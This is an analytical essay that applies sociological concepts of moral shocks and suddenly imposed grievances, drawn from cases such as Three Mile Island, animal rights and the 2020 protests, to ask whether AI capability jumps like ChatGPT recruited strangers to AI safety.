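# Moral shocks, suddenly imposed grievances and recruitment to AI safety

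## What are moral shocks and suddenly imposed grievances?

Moral shocks and suddenly imposed grievances are concepts from the sociology of social movements, which studies why people protest, organise and join causes. The American sociologist Edward Walsh, who studied nuclear power, proposed the suddenly imposed grievance in 1981. It is a dramatic, unexpected and highly publicised event, such as an accident or a court ruling, that gives people a new complaint and encourages them to protest. James Jasper, who studied nuclear power and animal rights, introduced the moral shock in the 1990s. It is an unexpected event or piece of information that outrages a person enough to incline them to political action, whether or not they know anyone in the movement.

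AI safety is the research, policy work and activism aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Several events in its history may count as moral shocks, suddenly imposed grievances or both. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, years before most specialists had expected a machine to do it. OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023. Whether it is right to say that each of these events shocked people into the cause depends on what the two sociologists claimed, and their claims differed. Both were also arguing against a theory that left little room for sudden events.

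### Why sociologists stopped looking at grievances

In the 1960s and early 1970s, most American sociologists explained protest by what people were unhappy about. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) found that the three most influential accounts of the time all assumed that discontent grows, people come to share a belief about its cause, and a movement follows. The evidence for this was poor. Several studies had found little or no relation between how deprived people were (or felt) and whether they took part in collective action.

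The economist Mancur Olson had raised another, logical problem in 1965. A movement that wins cleaner air or a new law wins it for everybody, including people who stayed at home. So a person who wants the result has a reason to let others do the work, which sociologists call free riding. If free riding is sensible, misery alone cannot explain why anybody protests.

McCarthy and Zald argued for resource mobilization theory, the view that movements rise when money, organisation and networks become available, since grievances are always plentiful. They borrowed an assumption that its originators had called extreme, that "there is always enough discontent in any society" to fill a movement's ranks if the movement is well organised and has the backing of some established elite. For some purposes they went further and allowed that "issue entrepreneurs" can define or even create the discontent. In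 the same year, Craig Jenkins and Charles Perrow similarly described grievances as "relatively constant and pervasive", which would mean that grievances cannot explain why protest breaks out in one year and not the year before.

McCarthy and Zald's best illustration is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly. They conceded that old people needed money for medical care. But the groups of senior citizens who lobbied for the programme formed only after the legislation was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining. The existing need became a campaign only when an outside organisation, a lobbying group set up by the AFL-CIO trade union federation, organised the elderly.

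Two other parts of McCarthy and Zald's scheme matter for AI safety. One is the "conscience constituent", a supporter who does not stand to gain personally, such as a Northern white liberal who backed the civil rights movement in the South. The other is the distinction between opinion and action. They defined a social movement as a set of opinions in a population in favour of some change, and treated the organisations that pursue the change as separate from it. By this definition, a movement can be very large while almost nobody in it does anything. To guess whether people would act on their opinions, they looked at how well organised those people already were.

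### Three Mile Island and Walsh's objection

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in the second reactor of the Three Mile Island power station, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. Two days later the state's governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, but far more people left than he had advised.

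This case was hard to explain for anyone who treated grievances as constant. The Harrisburg region had an accident that spring, but no obvious influx of new money or organisers. Walsh studied the protests that followed, and Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, summarise his result as a strong increase in anti-nuclear mobilization in the region. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) later compared activists from four community organisations that had formed in response to the accident. Walsh objected that some grievances arise suddenly, so they can help to explain why protest begins when it does.

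His definition requires the event to be unexpected, dramatic and publicised. It has to be unexpected because people adjust to what they see coming. Publicity matters because many modern hazards are invisible, so people have to be told about them. Koopmans and Duyvendak point out that after the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, hardly anyone outside the immediate surroundings could have noticed anything without the authorities and the news media.

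Walsh criticised the theory but did not reject it entirely. Koopmans and Duyvendak note that he acknowledged that the level of mobilization in the Harrisburg region before the accident also mattered. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), a study of how citizens organise around radioactive waste, quotes him as saying that one condition that makes new groups more likely is that "an organized protest ideology is already available". By 1979, anti-nuclear activists had been making their case for years, so frightened residents already had an explanation of what had gone wrong and what to demand. The Argonne study adds that technological accidents may be especially likely to produce groups because people think that scientists understand man-made risks and that somebody could control them, which makes it seem worthwhile to demand action.

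Walsh's definition of a suddenly imposed grievance covers the event, the complaint and the encouragement to protest. It includes no claim about what a person feels or whom they know.

### Jasper's moral shock

Jasper set out the concept of moral shock in *The Art of Moral Protest* (1997) and in earlier work with Jane Poulsen. He thought that resource mobilization theorists, in their hurry to show that protesters were rational, had left emotion out of their explanations. Goodwin and Jasper (2006) restate the definition in *Emotions and Social Movements*. It has several parts, which can occur separately in practice.

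The trigger of a moral shock must be unexpected, and it can be an event or a piece of information. The information can already be known to others, as long as it is new to the person who experiences the shock. Goodwin and Jasper take the word "shock" literally, as a bodily feeling comparable to vertigo or nausea.

For the shock to be moral, the surprise must then turn into outrage, which requires a sense that something wrong has happened or that someone is doing wrong. Someone who watches a machine do something astonishing and feels only wonder, or only alarm, has not had a moral shock. Goodwin and Jasper distinguish dread, which can paralyse people, from anger, which can move them to act.

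Jasper held that a shock leads to protest only if the person understands what happened and why it violates something they value. That understanding can come after the emotion, though. Goodwin and Jasper describe experiments in which William Gamson and his collaborators exposed ordinary people to misconduct by an authority figure. The participants became hostile to the authority before they had worked out any account of the injustice. In such cases, activists can supply the explanation and someone to blame.

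The last part of Jasper's concept is an inclination towards political action, which may not lead to any action. A person may leave a film about slaughterhouses determined to do something, but find no group nearby and do nothing. The concept also covers people like this, who don't appear on membership lists.

Including the inclination to act in the definition of a moral shock risks making explanations circular. Goodwin and Jasper criticise older theorists of the crowd for a similar problem, relying on emotions that are hard to identify "except through the very actions they are meant to explain". If the only sign that a person was morally shocked is that they joined, then saying that the shock made them join explains nothing. Anyone using the concept needs evidence of the outrage that is separate from the joining.

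Jasper and Poulsen argued that organisers can set off a moral shock in strangers by using a condensing symbol, an image or phrase that quickly conveys both the facts of a complaint and the feeling behind it. For example, someone who sees a photograph of a monkey strapped into laboratory apparatus can see that the animal is suffering and that people arranged this deliberately. She may well conclude that the institution in charge sees nothing wrong with it. A friend in the movement could explain all this over months of conversation, but a stranger stopping at a table in the street gives it perhaps thirty seconds. The symbol therefore partly substitutes for a personal tie.

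A moral shock works only on people who already hold the relevant values. Someone who regards laboratory animals as equipment will not be shocked by a photograph of them. Goodwin and Jasper call such sensibilities the "raw materials" of mobilization, and name compassion for animals as the most important precondition of the animal protection movement. They also cite Michael Young's research on American evangelicals of the 1830s, who began to demand an immediate end to slavery with an urgency that had been unthinkable a few years earlier. These evangelicals already knew about slavery and had long treated it as a metaphor for the sinfulness of Christians, but they had now come to see slavery itself as a sin.

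### An event and a reaction

Walsh's term "suddenly imposed grievance" refers to a kind of event, while Jasper's "moral shock" refers to a person's reaction. *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling in which the US Supreme Court recognised a right to abortion, fits Walsh's definition well because it was a dramatic and much-publicised court decision. Kristin Luker's research, as Goodwin and Jasper report it, found that the ruling shocked certain women, mainly Catholic housewives, into lives of activism. Other Americans welcomed it or barely noticed it.

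The proposed mechanisms differ too. Goodwin, Jasper and Francesca Polletta have described Walsh's as essentially cognitive, in that the suddenness of the event draws attention to a problem that people might otherwise have overlooked. In Jasper's account, the event first draws attention, and outrage then moves people to act.

Jasper's definition opens with "an unexpected event", which invites some confusion, and later scholars have moved towards using the term for the event itself. *Moral Shocks and (De) mobilization*, an article on the Palestinian liberation movement, defines moral shocks as events or critical junctures that spark visceral reactions. This usage is convenient for historians of organisations but risky for studying recruitment, because a researcher could call the release of ChatGPT a moral shock based on the headlines alone, without checking whether anyone was outraged.

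A suddenly imposed grievance, which is an event, and a moral shock, which is a reaction, can each occur without the other. Chernobyl is probably the best example of the event without much sign of the reaction. Koopmans and Duyvendak treat it as a suddenly imposed grievance that struck several countries at once, and argue that in the first weeks Western European countries did not differ substantially in how badly it affected them. They counted the anti-nuclear protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries. Protest surged in West Germany, but they detected no change in the Netherlands, where the few rallies drew a few dozen people. Many Dutch people may still have had a moral shock, since newspaper counts cannot show whether people were horrified in private. But the Dutch case does show that a sudden, frightening and heavily reported disaster can occur without a visible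 increase in protest.

The reverse case, a shock without a new public event, is common in animal rights. Wrenn, a sociologist who reviewed Jasper and Poulsen's work, suggests that moral shock may explain how someone becomes a vegan without knowing any vegans. Her example is her own childhood in a rural Appalachian town where the idea of animal rights was almost completely foreign. Farms and laboratories had been using animals in much the same way for decades, but a thirteen-year-old's discovery of this may still be sudden, even without an accident or court ruling to prompt it.

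A third idea is close to Walsh's. David Snow and three colleagues argued in the journal Mobilization (1998) that collective action becomes more likely when something disrupts, or threatens to disrupt, the "quotidian", the routines and expectations that people take for granted in daily life. Three Mile Island disrupted daily life for families who packed their cars and left. This condition is narrower than publicity, because an event can fill the newspapers for a week without changing how anyone gets to work. It also differs from outrage, because a person can be furious about a distant laboratory while their own routine stays the same.

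### What follows about strangers

A prior tie here means a personal or organisational link, formed before the event, to people already active in the cause. A stranger is a recruit without a prior tie. Recruitment means a first act, such as joining a group, attending a protest or taking a job in the field. A change of opinion alone does not count as recruitment.

McCarthy and Zald expected movements to recruit few strangers unless an organisation had the means to find them. They expected organised action to come from populations that already have dense internal organisation, and to grow with money and staff. In their view, a dramatic event might help an organiser but would not do much by itself.

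Walsh's concept implies that protest will be higher after the event than before it, other things being equal. It implies nothing definite about ties. If every new activist around Three Mile Island had come in through a neighbour who was already a member, the accident would still have given them a new complaint and he would still have been right. (Cable and colleagues did find that in two of their four communities recruitment was less likely to follow established social networks, but that was a discovery about those places and no part of the original definition.)

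The prediction about strangers is therefore mainly Jasper's, and people sometimes overstate it. He held that a moral shock can incline a person to act even if they know nobody in the movement. He did not say that most recruits are strangers, or that people with friends in a movement are immune to shocks. Goodwin and Jasper cite Deborah Gould's research on gay and lesbian activism, but many of the people she studied were already involved. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld a law against sodomy in *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Anger at the ruling, and at the government's inaction on AIDS, helped move the community from quiet lobbying and volunteering to militant groups such as ACT UP. This case fits Jasper's theory easily but does not test the part about strangers.

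People who don't know any activists can still be drawn into a movement by ties to the people suffering harm. Sharon Nepstad and Christian Smith found that many of the American churchgoers who mobilized against US policy in Central America in the 1980s had come to know Central Americans through returning missionaries and through refugees sheltered by their congregations. Reports of the CIA's part in mining Nicaraguan harbours shocked them because they felt they knew the victims.

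Suppose membership of a cause doubles in the months after a famous event. If nearly all the newcomers already knew a member, Walsh may still be right about the event, but the growth doesn't support Jasper's claim about strangers. If many knew nobody in the movement and cite the event and their outrage at it, that considerably strengthens his claim. If the doubling coincides with a large new grant that paid for recruiters, McCarthy and Zald's explanation is the simplest.

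### AI safety before 2016

Before AlphaGo's match, the AI safety field was small and rather bookish. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Much of the discussion happened online, especially on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, and among effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a wider audience. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million, a large sum for the field at the time, for research grants through the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit. The field resembled the pattern McCarthy and Zald described, with a few organisations, some wealthy patrons and very little mass membership. Some cities had local discussion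 groups, but there was no standing protest organisation, so joining usually meant donating, attending a workshop or trying for one of a small number of research posts. Because so much of the argument was in books and on public forums, a person could also follow it for years without meeting anyone involved. Such people knew the ideas but had no personal ties to the field, so it is simplest to count them separately, as readers.

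## Did shocks recruit strangers in earlier movements?

In some earlier movements, shocks brought in people who knew no activists, and animal rights is the best-documented case. But the evidence is thinner than the idea's popularity suggests. Several of the main studies questioned only people who had already joined. In other cases, people reacted to a shocking event but heard about it, or decided to act on it, through friends, a congregation or a community they already belonged to.

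### Animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters

The best-known test is *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995), by Jasper and Poulsen, who are proponents of the theory. They surveyed protesters in two movements about why they took part, using both face-to-face interviews and mail-back questionnaires. According to Walgrave and Verhulst (2011), in *Selection and response bias*, the samples were 273 people who protested against nuclear power at Diablo Canyon, a plant on the Californian coast, in 1984; 270 who protested against animal experiments in New York in 1988; and 30 at a protest on that issue in Berkeley the same year.

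Fewer animal rights protesters than anti-nuclear protesters gave family, friends or earlier activism in other causes as reasons for being there. Jasper and Poulsen concluded that anti-nuclear organisers mainly activated existing networks, while animal rights organisers appealed directly to newcomers, often with shocking pictures and descriptions. They argued more generally that where there are no networks, moral shocks "may be necessary for recruiting strangers".

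This result counts slightly against the view that big public events do the recruiting. The anti-nuclear movement had the Three Mile Island accident, which made news worldwide, and the animal rights movement had no event on that scale. Yet the animal rights protesters relied less on people they knew. The shocks that reached them often came from material that organisers had chosen, printed and handed out. This may work because a leaflet usually gives an organisation's address, whereas a news report about an accident usually doesn't.

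The survey is also a limited test of the claim about strangers. It covered only people who turned up, so it cannot show how many others saw the same photographs and stayed away. Walgrave and Verhulst could give no response rate for it, so we can't tell how typical the respondents were. Respondents who gave friends a low rating as a reason may still have had friends in the movement, since someone who knows two activists may sincerely credit the photograph. To count strangers, a researcher would have to ask people whom they knew in the movement and since when.

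### Who joined after Three Mile Island

Edward Walsh and Rex Warland's *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident* (1983) compared members of local protest organisations with residents who agreed with them but had not joined. The issue was whether the power station should restart, and only about 5% of people living near it were undecided.

According to a 2021 summary of the article, 87% of the people who opposed the restart were free riders, as were 98% of those who supported it. So roughly one opponent in eight took part in an organised group. Pennsylvania had no prominent anti-nuclear movement before the accident, so this was a large increase, and Walsh was right that the event mattered. But most opponents did not join a group, even though they lived near a reactor that had partly melted.

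Their reasons are informative. Only about a quarter fitted Mancur Olson's picture of someone who calculates that others will do the work. The most common reason, which slightly more people gave, was that they did not know of any active group. A shock may incline a person to act, but it doesn't tell them where the meeting is. (Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema later measured how a movement loses sympathisers at each step between agreeing with it and turning up.)

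The activists also differed from the free riders before the accident. They were more likely to be liberal and to have already opposed nuclear power, and they had been more involved in politics. They also had more connections outside the affected area. These differences suggest that the accident mostly recruited people who were already inclined to be political. They don't prove that the activists knew anti-nuclear campaigners, since a person can be active in a political party without knowing anyone in an environmental group.

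Low participation did not prevent political change. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the accident to consider how Americans might respond if AI visibly caused serious but not catastrophic damage. It argues that the public became much more worried about nuclear safety and successfully demanded more regulation. This is compatible with Walsh and Warland's figures, because an event can change opinion and law substantially even if most of the people it alarms never join a group. Neither a poll nor a new regulation is therefore evidence of recruitment.

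Cable and colleagues then looked at how the activists had come in, using survey data, newsletters and fieldwork in four communities near the plant. They found two routes:

- In two communities, recruitment was less likely to follow established social networks. People formed practical alliances with others who had the same complaint.
- In two larger communities, many of the activists had protested before, and they drew in others through existing friendships.

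Everybody in the study had lived through the same accident, so the event alone cannot explain the difference. It plausibly depended on whether each place already had experienced protesters. In a town that did, a worried resident might well know one of them. Where there were few, residents had to find one another, and they had the accident in common. Two years later the groups still differed significantly in their networks and ideology.

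The first route is probably the best evidence that an event, rather than an organiser's leaflet, can bring strangers into activism, but the evidence comes from two communities. The places with more experienced protesters were also larger, so it is hard to say whether experience, size or something else made the difference. People living near the reactor also had a personal stake, which few events give to people who only read about them.

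Further from Three Mile Island, the accident drew attention to groups that already existed. The Clamshell Alliance had spent several years organising nonviolent demonstrations against the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. In *45 years after Three Mile Island, we need a 'No Nukes' comeback* (Waging Nonviolence, 2024), a former staff member recalls that the group's office became "a hive of activity" after the accident, with calls from around the world. The former staff member mentions calls from activists and journalists, but none from newly outraged members of the public.

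Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak compared reactions to Chernobyl and attributed the contrast between West Germany and the Netherlands to national politics. Their comparison is another reason not to expect the same event to produce the same response everywhere. However, they counted protests, so their data cannot show whether the West German protesters were newcomers or experienced activists.

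### Outrage that travelled through existing ties

The 1980s campaign against US policy in Central America seems at first to support Jasper's account of moral shocks. Americans took considerable risks, including prison, for people in countries most other Americans knew little about. Nepstad and Smith, in *Passionate Politics* (2001), used survey data and nearly sixty in-depth interviews with activists to find out why religious Americans were so prominent in the campaign.

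Nepstad and Smith argue that people became outraged only if two conditions held. The first, cognitive accessibility, means that a person's organisations and relationships lead them to hear about the wrong. About 3,900 North American missionaries had served in Central America between 1959 and the start of Ronald Reagan's presidency, and many came home and talked to their congregations. By the beginning of 1983, more than 45 churches and synagogues had offered to shelter refugees, who told their stories in church halls as they travelled. The second condition, subjective engageability, means that a person's values and identity make them feel they must respond. Many congregations already taught that faith required work for peace and justice.

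Personal ties also affected whom people believed. The White House blamed the region's wars on Soviet and Cuban communism, while the missionaries blamed American support for brutal forces. Churchgoers trusted the missionaries as fellow Christians who had lived there for years. Even so, one activist recalled thinking at first that a refugee's story was "too incredible" and only later realising that the man was telling the truth.

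The events that Nepstad and Smith call moral shocks mostly intensified existing concern. On 1 September 1987, for example, a train ran over Brian Willson, a Vietnam veteran who was blocking weapons shipments at a naval station in California, and severed both his legs. Ten thousand people gathered in protest, and more than a thousand took part in a blockade of the tracks that lasted over two years. The demonstration had begun before he was hurt, so angry people had something to join.

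This partly counts against Jasper. A churchgoer who knew refugees but no activists could in principle have been a stranger to the movement, and Nepstad and Smith mention that many people from conservative traditions had been politically inactive before they joined. But a congregation that illegally sheltered refugees was part of the movement, so it is hard to separate strangers from people who already had ties to it. The interviews were with activists, so they cannot show how many people in the same congregations heard the same stories and did nothing.

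The *Bowers v. Hardwick* case differs because the people the ruling outraged were its targets. In her chapter of *Passionate Politics*, Deborah Gould used gay and lesbian newspapers, activists' documents and first-hand recollections to trace how the community talked about AIDS before and after June 1986. In the early years, leaders tended to turn anger into quieter feelings. At a candlelight procession in Chicago, one speaker told the crowd he was angry that nobody outside the community was helping, then advised them to turn their anger into love. The writer Larry Kramer had been voicing his fury since 1983, but Gould notes that people took about four years to heed his call for militant action.

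The change after the ruling was abrupt. Protesters in New York held their largest demonstrations since the 1970s. When some community leaders tried to end a sit-in after half an hour, the protesters refused and blocked traffic for almost four hours. More than six thousand people tried to disrupt the Statue of Liberty celebrations on 4 July. Gould found that the kind of militant language that now filled the gay press had almost never appeared there in the first five years of the epidemic.

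Gould calls the ruling a moral shock, but she argues that it might have produced shame or despair without the years of the AIDS epidemic that came before it. By mid-1986 doctors had reported more than 30,000 AIDS cases in the United States, and over half of those patients had died. Some people had begun to protest more angrily in 1985, when more than six hundred attended a meeting in New York about public hysteria over the disease. Gould also quotes Jasper's warning that "most people, in most cases, resign themselves to unpleasant changes".

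David Deitcher, a writer whom Gould cites, claimed that news of the ruling was enough to radicalise most gay people who had been apolitical. This would be important support for Jasper, but it is one person's impression, without a count behind it. Most of Gould's evidence shows people in an organised community becoming willing to do things they had previously avoided. *Mobilizing in the shadow of the law* (2010) similarly describes protests, successful appeals for donations and new coalitions after the ruling. The ruling was a major defeat for an existing campaign to repeal sodomy laws, so there were already organisations in place to ask for donations.

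### How much do friends matter?

Researchers generally think that friends matter a great deal in recruitment. Stefaan Walgrave, the political scientist who worked with Verhulst, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that research has firmly established that people are much more likely to join if a friend or acquaintance asks them. *Do Social Networks Really Matter in Contentious Politics?* (Passy and Monsch, 2012) cites a study of religious groups in which between 60% and 90% of adherents had links with members before they joined. It also reports that 78% of environmental activists in Milan had earlier connections with ecologists.

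Passy and Monsch nevertheless think that scholars have overestimated the importance of networks. They point to Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that sent mostly white Northern students to Mississippi to help Black people register to vote. About a third of the volunteers were not embedded in networks, although the work was dangerous. They also mention Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's objection that nearly everyone has social ties of some sort, so finding that activists have them is not very informative. The Milan figure would be much more informative alongside the share of the city's inactive residents who also knew an ecologist.

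Passy and Monsch suggest that personal ties probably matter most for risky or demanding activism, and less for activism such as animal rights protest. That would help reconcile Jasper and Poulsen's results with the rest of the literature. The suggestion seems reasonable but is far from established, because the findings they review conflict. Some researchers found private ties essential for risky protest, while others found that they mattered for protest without any risk, and the Freedom Summer volunteers are an exception that counts against the suggestion.

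Passy and Monsch interviewed forty activists, including a Swiss woman they call Lisa, whose case shows why the question is hard to settle. Lisa became indignant about the treatment of migrants while travelling, when she noticed that she could settle almost anywhere and they could not. Nobody in a movement had persuaded her, but it was through two friends from earlier protests that she joined an association that gives legal help to asylum seekers. Researchers could correctly attribute her activism to a moral reaction or to her network, depending on whether they asked why she cared or how she joined.

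The Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 are the largest case in which researchers have compared participants with everyone else. *Black Networks Matter* (Simonson, Block and colleagues, 2024) reports that a database of protest events recorded five protests about policing or racial justice in the entire United States on the weekend of 23 and 24 May. On Monday 25 May, police officers in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, and witnesses posted videos of the murder. The database recorded 856 protests the following weekend, 95% of them associated with Black Lives Matter, and 1,212 the weekend after that.

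Few cases fit Walsh's idea of a suddenly imposed grievance as well as the 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder. Simonson and colleagues used large online surveys between June and December 2020, which reached more than 5,000 people who had protested and more than 100,000 who had not. They estimate that 4.5% of American adults took part, or over ten million people. About 52% of the protesters identified as white, whereas the movement's earlier participants had been overwhelmingly Black, so a very large number of the protesters were new to it.

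But Simonson and colleagues do not attribute this recruitment to the video alone. They argue that much of the information about when and where to protest came through social networks, as did some of the persuasion that the cause deserved a protest. The ties involved were often weak ones, to acquaintances or social media contacts, and they linked people who were outside the movement. Black people mobilised one another online and prompted friends of other races to protest by describing their own experiences of racism.

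Many of these protesters were strangers in the strict sense, because neither they nor their friends had been active in the cause. But they saw the same video as everyone else, and then someone they knew mentioned a march, so the shock did not replace a personal tie in the way Jasper and Poulsen described. A survey limited to whether people had known an activist would not record that contact.

Findings from 2020 may not generalise. The pandemic had closed schools and offices, which gave many people free time and new grievances, while the risk of infection kept others at home. The surveys also used paid online panels, with quotas and weights to make the respondents resemble the population. Simonson and colleagues think that using paid respondents may explain why their turnout estimate is lower than the 6% to 7% in other polls, since people who answer surveys without pay may also be more willing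 to give their time to a cause.

### Doubts about shocking images

Animal rights remains Jasper and Poulsen's strongest case, and the sociologist Corey Lee Wrenn, who became an activist in a town with no other activists, is in some ways an ideal example. Wrenn says she was thirteen and watching a cooking programme with her mother when the presenter visited a butcher's shop with pigs' heads hanging from the ceiling. She immediately became a vegetarian. Soon afterwards she wrote to the campaign group PETA, which sent her even more shocking material, and she decided that she would become a vegan as soon as she left home.

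No activist had arranged for Wrenn to see the pigs' heads, but her next step depended on an organisation that a child in rural Appalachia could find and write to. She doesn't treat her story as typical, and notes from her reading of Elizabeth Cherry's work that most people become vegans because they know other vegans.

Wrenn (2013), in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, reviewed the research and concluded that vivid descriptions of suffering can help recruitment, but that their success depends on the viewer's existing beliefs and identity. She was responding to a claim that abolitionists, who want to end all use of animals, fail to recruit because they don't describe suffering vividly enough. Her main doubt is about what people conclude from a shocking image. Most people in her society think that using animals is acceptable if the animals are treated well,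 so a person can be horrified by footage of a slaughterhouse and respond by buying meat with a higher welfare label, without joining the abolitionists.

Shocks may also wear activists down. For *Shocked or Satiated?*, Wrenn (2023) interviewed twenty-five new and established animal rights activists by email. Many thought disturbing images were useful for outreach, but the established activists mostly avoided looking at them. Wrenn reports in her summary of the study that most had felt traumatised or demoralised by exposure, particularly those with five or more years in the movement. The sample was small and limited to people who agreed to be interviewed, and the study did not examine whether shocks recruit. But it suggests that counting new members soon after a shock could overstate how many will stay, especially if the movement keeps showing them what upset them.

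### When shocks have recruited strangers

These cases suggest some conditions under which a shock is likely to recruit people without prior ties. The cases come from a handful of mostly American movements, so the conditions are better treated as predictions to check against new events than as laws.

1. **There are few experienced activists nearby.** The share of strangers among new recruits should be highest in places with little earlier protest, as in two of the communities near Three Mile Island. It should also fall as a movement grows, because more and more people will know a member before the next event.

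2. **People can easily find a group.** Where groups are scarce or obscure, an event should produce many worried people and few members, and those who did nothing should often say that they knew of no group. Opening a local branch should then increase joining even without a new event.

3. **There is somebody to blame.** People who join should be able to say who did wrong and what they ought to have done instead, and they should say so more often than people who were equally frightened but stayed at home. An event that causes amazement or dread without an obvious culprit should change opinions more than it changes membership.

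4. **The newcomers already held the relevant values.** Surveys from before the event should show that future recruits differed from their neighbours, as the activists at Three Mile Island apparently did. If the recruits looked like a cross-section of the public beforehand, this condition is wrong.

5. **The first step is cheap.** Strangers should make up more of the people at a legal march than of those who risk arrest or change careers. This is the least certain prediction, given the Freedom Summer volunteers.

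6. **Someone passes on the invitation.** Even after an event that everybody has seen, most newcomers should report that they heard about their first protest or meeting from a person they knew, although that person need not have been an activist. If most of them found it through the news or a search and came alone, shocks can replace personal ties to a greater extent than the 2020 protests suggest.

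## What would show that a jump in AI capability recruited strangers?

A capability jump, as used here, is a public demonstration that an AI system can do something most observers did not expect so soon. AlphaGo, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 are candidates. These were successes, whereas the shocks in earlier movements were mostly accidents, court rulings, killings and pictures of suffering. It isn't obvious that a success can give anyone a grievance. Even if it can, a rise in new members afterwards would not by itself show that the success had recruited them.

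### Is a capability jump the right kind of event?

Walsh's and Jasper's definitions, together with David Snow's idea of disrupted routines, suggest five tests. The event should be unexpected and widely seen, and people should feel that it is wrong, be able to attribute it to someone, and be personally worse off because of it. An event could fail one test and still move people (a moral shock, for instance, doesn't require them to be personally worse off), but an event that fails most of them is unlikely to recruit strangers.

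| Test | Reactor accident | Impressive AI demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unexpected | Yes for most residents, though opponents of nuclear power had warned of one | Yes for most observers, less so for people who follow the research |
| Widely seen | Yes, through the news | It varies: a free chatbot reaches far more people than a technical paper |
| Felt as a wrong | Usually | Only if the viewer concludes that somebody is taking an unacceptable risk |
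| Attributable to someone | Yes, to the plant's owner or the regulator | The developer is known, but many people will admire it |
| Imposes a cost | Yes: evacuation, worry, possible radiation | Usually nothing on the day, though some viewers foresee losing work |

The philosophical article *Moral Shock* argues that other people's conduct often shocks us even when we expected it, contrary to the common view that shock is an intense form of surprise. Some of the most likely recruits to AI safety had been reading forecasts of rapid progress for years. Such a person might have felt sick on seeing GPT-4 because it confirmed the forecasts. Jasper's definition, read strictly, excludes this person, so it seems better to record how surprised people were than to exclude everyone who expected the jump.

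The publicity for ChatGPT was also unusual because OpenAI sought it, whereas no power company wants the public to see a valve stick open. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) describes the launch as a carefully staged media event, in which OpenAI put the system on a public web page and invited everyone to try it for free. Many people therefore first experienced modern AI directly through a product that its maker was proud of.

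### A demonstration that delights people

A demonstration usually harms nobody, and many people enjoy it. A member of Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest movements, makes this point in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*: people are "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it", and the risks often feel too abstract or distant. The article adds that trigger events tend to amplify movements that already exist, and that AI had not yet had one. (It predates the AI incidents of summer 2026.)

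Early reactions on Twitter fit this description. In *ChatGPT*, Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an emotion classifier over 334,808 tweets about the chatbot from its first ten weeks. The classifier labelled about 70% of them neutral, 17.6% joyful and 9.8% surprised, while anger, sadness, fear and disgust together made up 2.7%. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (Koonchanok, Pan and Jang, 2023) followed the discussion until June 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and found it largely neutral to positive, with negative sentiment falling.

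Even the negative tweets seldom fit Jasper's idea of a moral shock. A separate sentiment classifier rated nearly 60,000 of the tweets in Leiter and colleagues' collection as negative. When the researchers read twenty of these, thirteen expressed frustration with the model, for instance because it might get facts wrong, which is mostly a complaint about a product. Among twenty tweets that the emotion classifier had labelled fearful, nine called ChatGPT scary because it was so capable. This is closer to the worry behind AI safety, but it is dread with little sign of outrage.

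These averages may matter less than they seem to, because a small field could grow many times over from a tiny minority of a large audience. If 2.7% of the tweets were angry, sad, fearful or disgusted, that is still about 9,000 tweets. The classifiers also make mistakes (a hand check of forty tweets found nine wrong sentiment labels), and Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public. Still, the figures make it unlikely that most people saw the launch as an injury.

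People can react very differently to a new model when it takes something away from them. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protests that broke out when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which some ChatGPT users had become attached to. OpenAI presented the new model as its most advanced, but these users experienced the change as a loss. Within hours, thousands of them were posting petitions, testimonials and complaints. From 1,482 posts on X, the study concludes that taking away users' choice was a key mechanism in turning individual grievances into a collective protest. OpenAI reversed its policy. The protesters are hardly recruits to AI safety, since they wanted an AI system back. Still, their protest suggests that it is worth testing whether a new model has taken something away from the people who react to it.

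### A harm that has not happened yet

A grievance can also concern a future harm, as it did for most Western Europeans after Chernobyl. Koopmans and Duyvendak note that the consequences of the radiation lay in the future and would be detectable only through statistics. People's fears depended heavily on what the authorities told them. At Kehl, in West Germany, children were not allowed on the grass and people left the lettuces uneaten, while across the Rhine bridge the French authorities considered very similar lettuces harmless.

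Goodwin and Jasper also treat indignation at perceived threats as central to political rhetoric. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the expectation of advanced AI alone could provoke serious social conflict. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail.

So a capability jump can qualify, but the viewer has to infer more. Someone who reads that a reactor has partly melted needs only to believe the news, while someone who watches a program win at Go has to conclude that machines will soon do much more than play Go, that this could end very badly, and that the people building them are wrong to continue. Few people will reach all of these conclusions quickly on their own. People who already know the arguments have most of this reasoning in place, which suggests that capability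 jumps should move them more easily than people who have never come across the subject.

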